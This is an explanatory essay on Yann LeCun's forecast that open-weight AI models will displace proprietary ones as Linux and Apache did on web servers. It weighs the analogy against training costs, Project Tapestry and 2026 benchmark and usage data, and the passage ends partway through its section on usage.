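# Yann LeCun's argument that open-source AI will win as Linux and Apache did

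## What LeCun said, and how he used it to defend Llama

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He began researching image recognition at Bell Labs in 1988, became a professor at New York University in 2003, and joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013, where he set up the research laboratory FAIR and later became chief AI scientist, according to his US Senate testimony (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He left Meta at the end of 2025. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and remains a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). The start-up works on systems that observe and interact with the physical world, which LeCun thinks language models cannot understand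 (Fortune, 2025).

Since 2023 LeCun has argued that AI models will follow the same path as the software that runs the web. A website runs on a server stack, which is a set of programs that includes an operating system to run the machine, a web server to answer requests from browsers, and a database to hold the content. In the 1990s companies such as Sun Microsystems and Microsoft sold these programs but kept the human-readable source code to themselves. Open-source programs, which anyone may read, use, change and pass on, then came to run most of the web. They included Linux (an operating system), Apache (a web server) and MySQL (a database). LeCun expects proprietary AI models, which a developer keeps on its own computers and offers only as a service, to lose in the same way.

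LeCun first made the argument while Meta was giving away Llama, its family of large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce their own). Meta released the first version in February 2023 to academics, government researchers and others who applied for it. Llama 2 followed that summer and was free for commercial use.

### Open weights and open source

Meta's Llama release consisted mainly of the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Training such a model took hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, according to a May 2023 New York Times article. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying for that training, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour.

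LeCun and Meta call Llama open source, but "open-weight" is more exact, and the difference matters for a comparison with Linux. A programmer with the Linux source code can read it, find and correct a fault, and rebuild the whole system. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and the weights alone aren't enough to rebuild the model, which takes the training code and the training data, or at least a detailed account of the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires such an account before it will call an AI system open source.

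Most of the field fails that test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Full publication is possible, though, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The complaint dates back to Llama 2, when Fast Company Middle East noted that Meta had kept the training data closed. LeCun has become a little more careful with the term. In a 2026 speech he said "open source AI platforms" and then corrected it to "open AI platforms".

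### The statements, from 2023 to 2026

The sentence "open-source AI will win as Linux and Apache did" summarizes things LeCun has said on many occasions and is not a quotation.

The earliest clear version of the argument is in LeCun's May 2023 interview with the New York Times. Someone had leaked the first Llama's weights onto the message board 4chan within days of the release, and Google and OpenAI were calling Meta's approach dangerous. "The platform that will win will be the open one," LeCun said. He thought consumers and governments would refuse to adopt AI controlled by a few companies, and he pointed out that the consumer internet had grown on open, communal standards. He does not mention Linux or Apache in the article.

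Four months later, in written testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dated 19 September 2023, LeCun listed Linux, Apache, MySQL and JavaScript as software on which the internet and all cloud computing services run. He said that an open model would create an industry standard in the same way. He also conceded that not every model can or should be open, and that proprietary models have a role.

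LeCun used the comparison to defend Llama in the questions afterwards. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, had already warned that publishing the weights of capable models helps foreign governments as much as it helps start-ups. He asked LeCun how one could give everybody access and still keep guardrails. LeCun answered that the systems released so far were basic infrastructure, of little use until somebody customised them for a particular job. He added that the infrastructure of the internet had started out commercial, and that open platforms then won because they were more secure and easier to customise. The exchange is in the hearing record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was a thin answer about guardrails, because LeCun explained why open platforms had spread but not what would restrain the people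 who misuse them.

LeCun was blunter on X (formerly Twitter). His posts are undated in an archive on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, but events in neighbouring posts suggest the ones quoted here are from October and November 2023. In one, he answered the objection that closed products have billions of dollars of investment behind them by citing the mid-1990s battle between Microsoft and Sun to supply the software of the internet. Each company had its own operating system, web server and browser. The example supports his case because open software ended up running the servers that both companies had spent heavily to win. In another post, he said open-source models would "soon become unbeatable".

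Around December 2023, LeCun shared someone else's post under the line "The business reason why open source AI platforms will win", according to another archive on Hugging Face. The post said that the story of open language models is the story of Linux, which lost consumers to Windows and Mac but became the internet's operating system. This post is probably the nearest source for the familiar wording, which is not LeCun's own. In the same weeks he was promoting a WIRED interview with the journalist Steven Levy, *How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun*, which introduced him as believing that AI will take over the world but will not subjugate humans. Around the turn of the year, he wrote that open foundation models (large models on which many products can be built) would "wipe out" closed ones as Wikipedia had wiped out commercial encyclopedias, in a post preserved in Hugging Face's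 *Yann LeCun Tweets*.

He took the argument to the UN Security Council on 19 December 2024, still as Meta's chief AI scientist; the 

The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024) is the verbatim record of the meeting. According to the United Nations summary, LeCun asked governments to help build a common resource by collecting cultural material, providing supercomputers in several regions and agreeing on a way to train a free and open foundation model together. He also asked them to align their rules so that regulation did not hinder such models.

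A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that startled American investors. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that people who saw this as China overtaking the United States were misreading it, and that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones". Open Source Ecology's *Open AI* reproduces the remark from the New York Times of 29 January 2025. LeCun's forecast had become a claim about the present, which can be checked against the record.

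By October 2025, LeCun had also taken part in a conversation for AI for Good, a United Nations programme. According to the summary of Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expected a few open platforms to dominate AI, much as Linux dominates computing infrastructure.

After he left Meta, the comparison became more pointed. At Davos in January 2026 he said of AI, "If it's not open source, it will just not be adopted" (quoted in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun*, 2026). A May 2026 podcast has a chapter titled "OpenAI Is the Next Sun Microsystems", which Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* summarises as a comparison with the move from Solaris, Sun's operating system, to Linux.

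The fullest version of the argument is LeCun's June 2026 keynote at UN Open Source Week in New York, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. In the late 1990s, LeCun said, anyone who wanted to start a website had to buy proprietary machines from Sun, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and others, with proprietary operating systems on top. In the early 2000s, commodity hardware and open-source software "completely wiped out" all of it. He meant the proprietary systems, since Dell and Hewlett-Packard survived. He said the same would happen to AI platforms, calling it "the direction of history" and "inevitable". The following month, on X, he asked a critic of open-weight releases whether releasing Linux and Apache had been "dumping" too.

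### What changed

LeCun's forecast hardly changed in three years, except that he gave proprietary models a role in his Senate testimony but none in the keynote.

LeCun was already calling open models unbeatable on X in 2023, within weeks of telling senators that there was room for both kinds, so his view did not simply shift from moderate to certain by 2026. He was speaking for his company before an intelligence committee, and the need to be careful there may explain much of the difference. The two positions are also compatible if he meant that closed products would survive but closed foundation models would not. In another post from the autumn of 2023, he described a future of free base models, with crowd-sourced fine-tuned versions above them and customised products on top, "possibly closed source".

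LeCun also changed his account of whom openness benefits. He told the Senate that sharing current tools would keep the United States ahead of its adversaries, with foundation models that represent American values. At the UN, he told delegates that it was dangerous to get their information through systems from a handful of companies in the United States and China. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him. Neither theme was new, since in May 2023 he was already asking whether people wanted a couple of powerful American companies to control every AI system. But an open model cannot easily serve both purposes, because a release that frees other countries from American suppliers also gives America's rivals the technology.

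### The argument in steps

The prediction comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is becoming infrastructure, a common platform on which other people build their products.
2. The market prefers open infrastructure, because it is cheaper, more secure and easier to adapt.
3. So open models will displace proprietary ones.

LeCun supports the first premise by arguing that AI assistants will become "a shared infrastructure like the internet is today", because he expects them to stand between people and nearly all digital information. Analytics India Magazine's *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees* quotes the phrase from one of his talks. He also points to how companies use models. When Nabla, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, moved from ChatGPT to open models, he called it a perfect example of why open platforms would underlie specialised applications.

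Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned this premise at the Senate hearing. He agreed that open source helps fundamental architecture spread, such as the protocols that route internet traffic. He was less convinced about specific, powerful models, which might not be as close to the infrastructure layer. Ding was discussing misuse, not market share, but his doubt also applies to LeCun's argument. If a leading model is more like a finished product than a protocol, the history of protocols is a poor guide to its future.

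The second premise is that buyers want open AI, and in the keynote LeCun stressed that the push came from the market and not only from governments. He added that organisations can preserve privacy by running an open system on their own machines. Earlier, in 2023, he had commented on a report that companies such as Salesforce and Wix were testing open models as a replacement for OpenAI's to save money, writing that open platforms were cheaper, more efficient and more customisable.

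There is a gap between the second premise and the conclusion, which LeCun half acknowledges. "In the end, people will just use the best system that's around," he said at the UN. If so, low price and easy adaptation are not enough, and open models must also be about as good as closed ones. He has offered two reasons to expect that. The first is that researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, so a closed laboratory can't keep its secrets and must either open up or fall behind. The second is that many contributors together can outdo a single company. He made this point by comparison with Wikipedia, and it is the hope behind Project Tapestry, his current effort to have institutions around the world train one open model without handing over their data.

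### Why he thinks open models should win

LeCun separately argues that open models *should* win, and this argument does not depend on the market. He starts from the claim that no AI system is free of bias. If a few proprietary assistants supply most people's information, then the languages, values and political leanings of a few companies will shape what everybody learns. He therefore wants people to have a wide choice of assistants, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model, so the variety has to come from an open one that each of them can fine-tune. In March 2024 he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

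One can accept this argument and reject the forecast. Somebody who expects closed models to win has more cause to worry about concentration. LeCun tends not to separate the argument from the forecast. In one post he praised a version of Llama for Kannada, a language of southern India, and said that open platforms *will* win because they can serve many languages and cultures. In the keynote he called the outcome inevitable and then asked governments to "embrace it and accelerate its progress". Help may bring an inevitable outcome sooner, but he also said that Tapestry needs political support, which makes the outcome sound less inevitable.

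LeCun uses the same argument to oppose limits on open models. He says he accepts regulation of products but opposes regulation of research and development, as well as any rules that would make open-source AI illegal or difficult. His replies to specific fears, such as bioweapons and hacking, are separate from this argument.

### Meta's interest in Llama

Meta had its own reasons to like the argument. The company earns nearly all its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it little in lost sales, while OpenAI needed customers to pay for access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in 2023 that he did not expect much near-term revenue from charging cloud companies to use its language models (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). According to the New York Times article, if developers everywhere built on Meta's tools, that could entrench the company for the next wave of technology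 and help it compete with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

Zuckerberg adopted the Linux comparison as company policy in an open letter of July 2024, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He recalled that the large technology companies had each developed a closed version of Unix, the family of operating systems that Linux imitates, and that Linux overtook them all. He expected AI to develop in a similar way. He also wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so openness did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that relied on such sales.

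Critics said that Meta had come late to the AI race and was embracing open source to disrupt the field with a powerful free model, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). This is a plausible account of Meta's motives, and Zuckerberg half concedes it in his letter, but it fits LeCun less well. He says that he had no technical influence on Llama, so he was not promoting a model of his own making. He did press for its release, however. By LeCun's account in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to open Llama 2, and he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued hard in favour until Zuckerberg agreed.

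Later events separated LeCun from Meta. According to Fortune (2025), after Llama 4 fell short of expectations that year, Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and put its young chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division, with LeCun reporting to him. Quartz pointed out that Zuckerberg's memo on "superintelligence" that year did not mention open source. By January 2026 LeCun was saying that he could not tell whether Llama's successor would stay open, though Meta did launch new open-weight models that August, according to Fortune's *Open Source* page.

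LeCun has kept making the argument, in stronger terms than before, now that Meta no longer pays him, which is good evidence that he believes it. He still has an interest in it, because he is a scientific adviser to the AI Alliance, the non-profit group behind Project Tapestry, which depends on governments and companies accepting that foundation models should be open. His sincerity also has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, Levy told him that people no longer saw Meta as the company carrying the torch for open AI, and LeCun replied, "Carrying the PyTorch." Much of the industry, including closed companies, builds its models with PyTorch, an open-source programming library that came out of his old laboratory.

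## Whether the forces that favoured Linux and Apache also favour open models

LeCun bases his forecast on the success of Linux and Apache, so its strength depends on why open software won on web servers and whether the same causes apply to AI.

### From Sun machines to Linux PCs

Unix, the system that Linux imitates, first spread through sharing. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote it at Bell Labs. Kelkar's *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (2026) recounts that AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, had little idea what to do with Unix and licensed it to universities for $150 to $800, free of royalties. Programmers in many laboratories read the source code and improved it. In the 1980s AT&T began to sell Unix in earnest, and hardware makers built versions for their own machines, including Sun's Solaris, Hewlett-Packard's HP-UX and IBM's AIX. A company that ran its website on Solaris in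 1996 usually bought the computer, the processor and the operating system from Sun.

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system) in 1991, and others combined it with free tools from Richard Stallman's GNU project. Linux ran on ordinary Intel PCs and worked like Unix, so administrators who knew Unix could switch without having to retrain from scratch. In 1995, some website operators who had been swapping fixes for a free web server from the University of Illinois combined them and released the result as Apache. Browsers and servers communicate through a public protocol, HTTP, so visitors couldn't tell which server program had sent them a page. A site owner could replace one Sun machine with a few cheap PCs, check that they could handle the work, and then replace the next.

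The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly attributes Apache's success to its design. Netscape and Microsoft kept adding features to their servers, while Apache stayed small and let anyone add an extension without asking permission. He thinks the design mattered more than the licence. Unix attracted collaborators under a proprietary licence, while OpenOffice, nominally open but built as one large block, never attracted many.

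Netcraft, a British company that has counted web servers since August 1995, found Apache on under 4% of sites in its first survey. Apache took first place in April 1996 and reached about 70% in late 2005. Microsoft's server lasted longer than O'Reilly suggests when he writes that it was "history" within a few years. It still had about a third of sites in 2008, and in July 2014 it briefly passed Apache in Netcraft's count of all sites, though many idle sites inflated that figure. Apache lost the lead in 2019 to nginx, a faster program first released in 2004, and by the mid-2020s Apache had a fifth of sites or less. Nginx is also open source, so open software kept the market after Apache lost its lead, which supports LeCun's general claim.

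His claim that the proprietary systems were "completely wiped out" holds up less well. Sun came closest to being wiped out. It published most of the Solaris code in 2005, bought MySQL in 2008, and sold itself to Oracle in a $7.4 billion deal that closed in January 2010, but Oracle still supports Solaris. Hewlett-Packard split in two in 2015, and the half that sells servers ended standard support for HP-UX only at the end of 2025. Dell prospered selling the standard Intel machines that displaced Sun's, so it doesn't belong on the list of losers. Microsoft still sells Windows Server, which many companies run on their internal networks. Proprietary Unix lost the web over about fifteen years, but proprietary server software survived elsewhere.

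In his 2026 keynote, LeCun also told his audience that unless they had an iPhone, their phone very likely ran an open-source operating system, according to Belshaw's transcript. He meant Android. Google publishes Android's base, and anybody may build a phone with it, but the app store, maps and other services that most buyers expect are proprietary, and Google licenses them to manufacturers on conditions. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for making manufacturers install its search app and browser to get the store, and partly for stopping them from selling phones with rival versions of Android. Android's open base had won, but Google still controlled much of what people did with it. If AI went the same way, LeCun's forecast would come true, but his worry about concentration would remain.

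### The training bill

By July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models, and dozens of companies, including OpenAI, had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). That month, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued that open weights deter investment. The investor Haseeb Qureshi explained Ball's point as "dumping", the trade-law term for selling goods abroad below cost or below their home price. LeCun asked whether releasing Linux had been dumping. David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, then asked whether any system on LeCun's list had cost $100 million to write.

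A made-up example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrates Ball's worry. In a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he imagined a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. During 2024 it also spends $1 billion training the next model, so it reports a loss of $800 million even though the first model doubled its money. In 2025 the second model earns $2 billion while a third costs $10 billion. Investors will accept such losses as long as each model pays for itself. But if somebody gives away a model as good as the first, customers will pay little more for either than it costs to run, the $200 million shrinks, and nobody has a reason to fund the second.

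LeCun's question is a fair reply up to a point. Linux did to Sun roughly what Ball fears open weights will do to AI companies, since few investors would have funded a new proprietary Unix after 2000. This did little harm, because the companies that used Linux kept paying to improve it. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who led IBM's Linux initiative in the early 2000s, describes how IBM helped organise a consortium of companies that supported Linux's development and later became the Linux Foundation. The comparison with open models therefore depends on whether anyone would pay for the next version after the proprietary sellers had given up.

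The literal answer to Manheim's question is yes. In 2008 the Linux Foundation estimated that rewriting the Linux kernel from scratch would cost $1.4 billion, and that rewriting all of Fedora 9, a free collection of the kernel and thousands of other programs, would cost $10.8 billion. It used a standard formula to convert the number of lines of code, about 200 million for Fedora, into years of programmers' work, then multiplied the years by salaries and overheads.

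But no single organisation paid that total. It is the sum of many small contributions over many years, most of which were worth making on their own. A company whose network card didn't work with Linux, for example, paid an engineer for a few weeks to make it work. Training a large model is a single project that somebody has to pay for before there is anything to release, and a tenth of the money does not buy a tenth of the result. The spending also has to be repeated, because developers replace a leading model within a year or so, often by training a new one, whereas Linux still uses code from the 1990s. Manheim picked a poor test, but he was right that the costs are of different kinds.

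Open-source advocates also make the dumping charge. IBM's David Cox, in *Open Source Wins*, accuses Microsoft of having dumped free copies of Windows on developing countries to keep Linux out. He sees the same tactic in AI developers who release "so-called open models" with secret training data and caps on how much revenue users may earn. His complaint differs from Qureshi's in who gives the product away and why. A rich company with another source of income can stop giving a product away when it no longer suits the company, and users can't carry on the work themselves, whereas Linux users always could.

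### Patches and weights

A programmer changes Linux by submitting a patch, which lists the lines removed and added. A maintainer reads it, asks for corrections, tests it and merges it. When two people work on different parts, maintainers can usually merge both patches, so Linux gains both improvements.

Fine-tuning a model changes millions or billions of its weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of those changes about what the model will now do. If one team makes a model better at law and another makes it better at Swahili, combining their changes may damage both improvements, because the same weights serve many purposes.

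Amodei made this objection in the same 2025 interview, when the host asked whether customers might replace Anthropic's models with free ones. "I don't think open source works the same way in AI," he said. Because nobody can see inside a model, he said, the benefit of many people building on one another's work "doesn't quite work in the same way". He called the question a red herring and said he asked only whether a new model was better than his own. Amodei sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the technical part of his objection is sound.

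One reply is that people build quickly on open models. The Linux Foundation's *We Have No Moat* lists five open-source competitors to Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, and takes their speed as typical of open development. These tools are mostly ordinary programs built around a model, though, and their code can be patched like any other. O'Reilly quotes his colleague Addy Osmani as saying, "Almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights". Osmani's colleagues constantly rewrite the software around the model instead. This is real open-source collaboration, but much of it works equally well with a closed model, so it gives open models little advantage.

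Another reply is that engineers can learn to combine weights. Murai Labs (2026) trained separate specialist models on code, science and fiction, then joined them with a router, a small added layer that learns which specialist is good at what. The joint model did 14.2% better than the best specialist. The gains were solid for models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (weights) but smaller at 6.9 billion. The result shows that separately trained models can be combined into a better one, but the smaller gain at the largest size is discouraging because leading open models now have a trillion or so parameters.

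### Who wants to share a model

Rival companies funded Linux together. An InfoWorld article, extracted in Briefly's *How much will openness matter to AI?*, argues that open source dominates when a technology becomes something "everyone needs but no one wants to compete on". A better kernel would not have won Google any searches from its rivals or brought Amazon more shoppers, so both put engineers to work on Linux and competed elsewhere.

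AI laboratories compete on the model itself. Amodei gives the example of a model improving from undergraduate to doctoral level in biochemistry. Perhaps 1% of consumers would care, he says, but a drug company like Pfizer might pay ten times as much. This value placed on improvement is probably the biggest difference from web servers. Once a server delivered pages reliably, a better one was worth little, because the visitor saw the same page. A better model gives better answers, and as long as some customers will pay for them, the company that has the model will want to keep it to itself.

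This could change, since companies once competed on operating systems too. Sun sold Solaris on its quality until Linux became good enough that few website owners cared about the difference. Models would reach the same point if they stopped improving, or if most customers stopped needing the improvements. Amodei put the chance of progress stalling within two years at 20 or 25%, and his host suggested that open models would then catch up.

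Most companies are not AI laboratories. A bank or a hospital needs a good model but gains nothing from owning a better one than its neighbour. Google was in the same position with Linux. Chipmakers gain from free models because people need chips to run them. These companies have good reason to share the cost of open models, and IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel took part in LeCun's Project Tapestry early on. But unlike the supporters of Linux, they have no cheap way to start.

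### The cost of each answer

Anyone could run Apache on a spare PC, and serving one more visitor cost almost nothing. A large model needs specialised chips with a lot of memory for every answer it produces. When Amodei's host remarked that open models were free, he answered, "It's not free." Somebody has to host the model and make it fast. In August 2026 he said that open models only partly relieve the concentration of economic power because they still take computing power to train and run, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

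Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) support open AI but reach a similar view in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. They call the weights alone "inert". Most people can use an open model only through a handful of hosting companies, and funders sometimes pay to train a model but seldom to run it. They compare this to a library whose books are free but so numerous that no reader can find one without hiring a guide.

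OpenAI and Anthropic have to buy chips too, so running costs don't in themselves favour closed models. Several hosts can offer the same open model and undercut one another, which should push its price down towards cost. The analogy is weaker on hardware. Cheap PCs were a large part of why Linux succeeded on servers, since they cost a fraction of a Sun machine, and large models have no such substitute for specialised chips yet. LeCun accepts this, and said at the UN that the cost of running models must fall by a factor of 20 to 100 before farmers in India could use AI assistants as he hopes.

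He also thinks closed services are too cheap to last. He cited an estimate that OpenAI spends about $15,000 a month to serve a heavy user who pays $200, with investors covering the difference. If so, open models will look more attractive when prices rise. Amodei denied in 2025 that Anthropic was losing money on its $200 subscriptions and said running its models was already fairly profitable. The two were talking about different companies a year apart, so both may be right.

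### Project Tapestry

Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026, is LeCun's answer to the cost of training. He concedes that releasing weights has not been enough. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), he says of today's open models that "almost no one shapes the process."

The method descends from federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. A coordinator sends the current model to every partner. Each partner trains it for a while on data that never leaves the building and sends back the new weights. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to partners with more data, and starts another round. For each weight in the model, the rule is

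w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k is the value that partner k sends back, n_k is the amount of data that partner has, and n is the total. Suppose three partners hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the data and return the values 1, 2 and 4 for some weight. The new value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9. A plain average would give 2.33, because the smallest partner would count as much as the largest.

Averaging works only if the partners' models stay close. Inside an ordinary data centre, the chips average their proposed corrections at every step, as Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* explains, but doing so over long distances leaves them idle most of the time. Partners on different continents so have to train alone for longer between merges, and their models drift apart in the meantime.

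Tapestry changes the basic recipe in several ways. Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, contrasts it with federated learning that trains face recognition on millions of phones. Tapestry would have one central node and tens of large partners with unequal hardware, who would train for longer between merges and use shared data as well as their own. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) adds that partners would send back deltas, which are the differences between the old weights and the new. If the weight in the example started at 1, the deltas would be 0, 1 and 3, and adding their weighted average to 1 would give 1.9 again. This would let the project keep a history of deltas, and maintainers could review each one and undo any that turned out badly. If they rejected the third partner's delta and kept the other shares unchanged, the weight would be 1.3.

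This copies how Linux handles patches and is the most direct reply to Amodei's objection, but it is only a partial one. A reviewer can test what a delta does to the model but can't read the delta itself, so a fault that the tests miss will get through. Undoing an old delta is also hard, because everyone's later training started from weights that already included it.

The first results came on 1 September 2026. Four sites, with partners that included the Indian consortium BharatGen and Monash University in Australia, trained and tuned shared models without moving training data. Local training continued when a partner lost its connection. Halving the number of merges while holding total training constant made the result about a third worse, so drift is a serious problem. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's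 updates.

Linux contributors submitted patches because they got something they needed in return. Tapestry is supposed to give a country a model that reflects its language and values, but the project hasn't yet shown that it can. Further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

Tapestry has not paid for a large training run either. According to the technical version of the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* site, the project plans to begin with an existing open-weight model and move to the consortium's own when it has enough computing power and data. Until then it depends on a model that somebody else paid to train. The roadmap calls for a small model built from scratch by the end of 2026 and an attempt at a frontier model from summer 2027 at the earliest, if the money and machines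 arrive. Splitting the bill makes it affordable for each partner without reducing the total, and a country that contributes nothing can still download an open model once it is finished.

### The case for public money

Governments are the obvious candidates to pay for something that everyone can use and nobody can charge for. Tan and colleagues want them to fund running and adapting open models as well as training them, through public institutions that answer to voters. Against the view that open source will eventually win if people are patient, which is close to LeCun's, they argue that well-funded private companies trained all the strongest open models and can stop releasing them whenever they like.

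Public money has already provided some of the computing power that open models need. BharatGen has secured 13,640 Nvidia H100 chips and nearly 10 billion rupees, according to Analytics India Magazine. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared European computers, which engineers had thought unfeasible. But the publicly funded OpenEuroLLM project met its first-year goals and still lacked the computing power for its final models, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps*.

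Critics expect public AI to be slow, wasteful and open to capture by private interests. Tan and colleagues respond with the examples of GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Those were great successes, but Hubble has been useful for more than thirty years and a leading model may be out of date in one, so a government would have to keep spending at the pace of the private laboratories. Apache offers some precedent for public funding, since it grew from a program developed at a publicly funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. But that was a small grant for a small program, and the market provided the rest. LeCun told the UN that there is market demand for open platforms this time too, but people can want a free model without being willing to pay for its training.

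## How open and proprietary models have fared so far

Netcraft could track competition between web servers by counting websites, but nobody can count AI models that way. "Winning" could also mean at least four things: having the most capable model, handling the most use, being the layer on which other people build, or earning the most money. LeCun mostly means being the layer on which others build, since he talks about platforms and infrastructure, but he also says people will use the best system around, so capability matters too. In late 2026, open models trail proprietary ones by some months in capability, lead in some kinds of use, and earn their developers a small fraction of the money.

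### Capability

Researchers usually express the gap between open and proprietary models as the time since a proprietary model first did as well as today's best open one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap averaged four months from January to late May 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

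"Not significantly better" is a generous test, because Epoch resamples its data many times to allow for error and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average gap would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5). Epoch had found an average gap of three months for 2023 to October 2025, so the gap was not narrowing.

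Mozilla's figures for 1 September 2026 are more favorable to open models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, the best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. Closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. But the leading scores soon rose. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, ahead of two closed models that scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The highest score in May was 159, by GPT-5.5 Pro.

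The newest figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that Anthropic's previous Fable had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows daily until a better open model comes out, so release-day figures understate how far behind open models usually are. Release-day lags also show no steady trend. The largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind two years later. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line on one benchmark and found that the gap would vanish around 3 December, though it warned against trusting a single benchmark.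 The gap on Raschka's index was 93 days on that date.

All these indexes rely heavily on public tests, and developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test. *How far behind are open models* (2026), co-written by Håvard Tveit Ihle, who created the private benchmark WeirdML, compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. It measured how many months after the first closed model the first open one reached each of a series of scores on each benchmark. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The private figure may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. But other specialised tests also suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in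 cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. For unfamiliar work, half a year seems a better estimate than three months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. It took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Open models could still be as far behind as before, because the leading closed developers have sped up too. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era,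 so by the time an open model matches the first closed agent, several newer closed models are out. Cloutier and colleagues also say that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work.

The indexes also leave out unreleased models. According to the same article, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so the gap between open and proprietary models could be months longer if measured from the end of training. That matters little for market share, since nobody can buy an unreleased model, but a laboratory can use one to build its next model.

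Whether open models' lag of a few months matters depends on the task. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in human working time. Mozilla concluded that either kind of model was adequate for tasks under eight hours and neither was for tasks over twelve, so the closed models' lead mattered only in between. This supports LeCun's argument, because most work falls under eight hours. But Mozilla counted a model as adequate if it succeeded about half the time, and customers would pay for one that fails less often. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will not keep up in every area, though they could still be good enough in many.

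### Use

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten busiest models on the service were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. The ranking counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On 3 August, DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, in number of requests.

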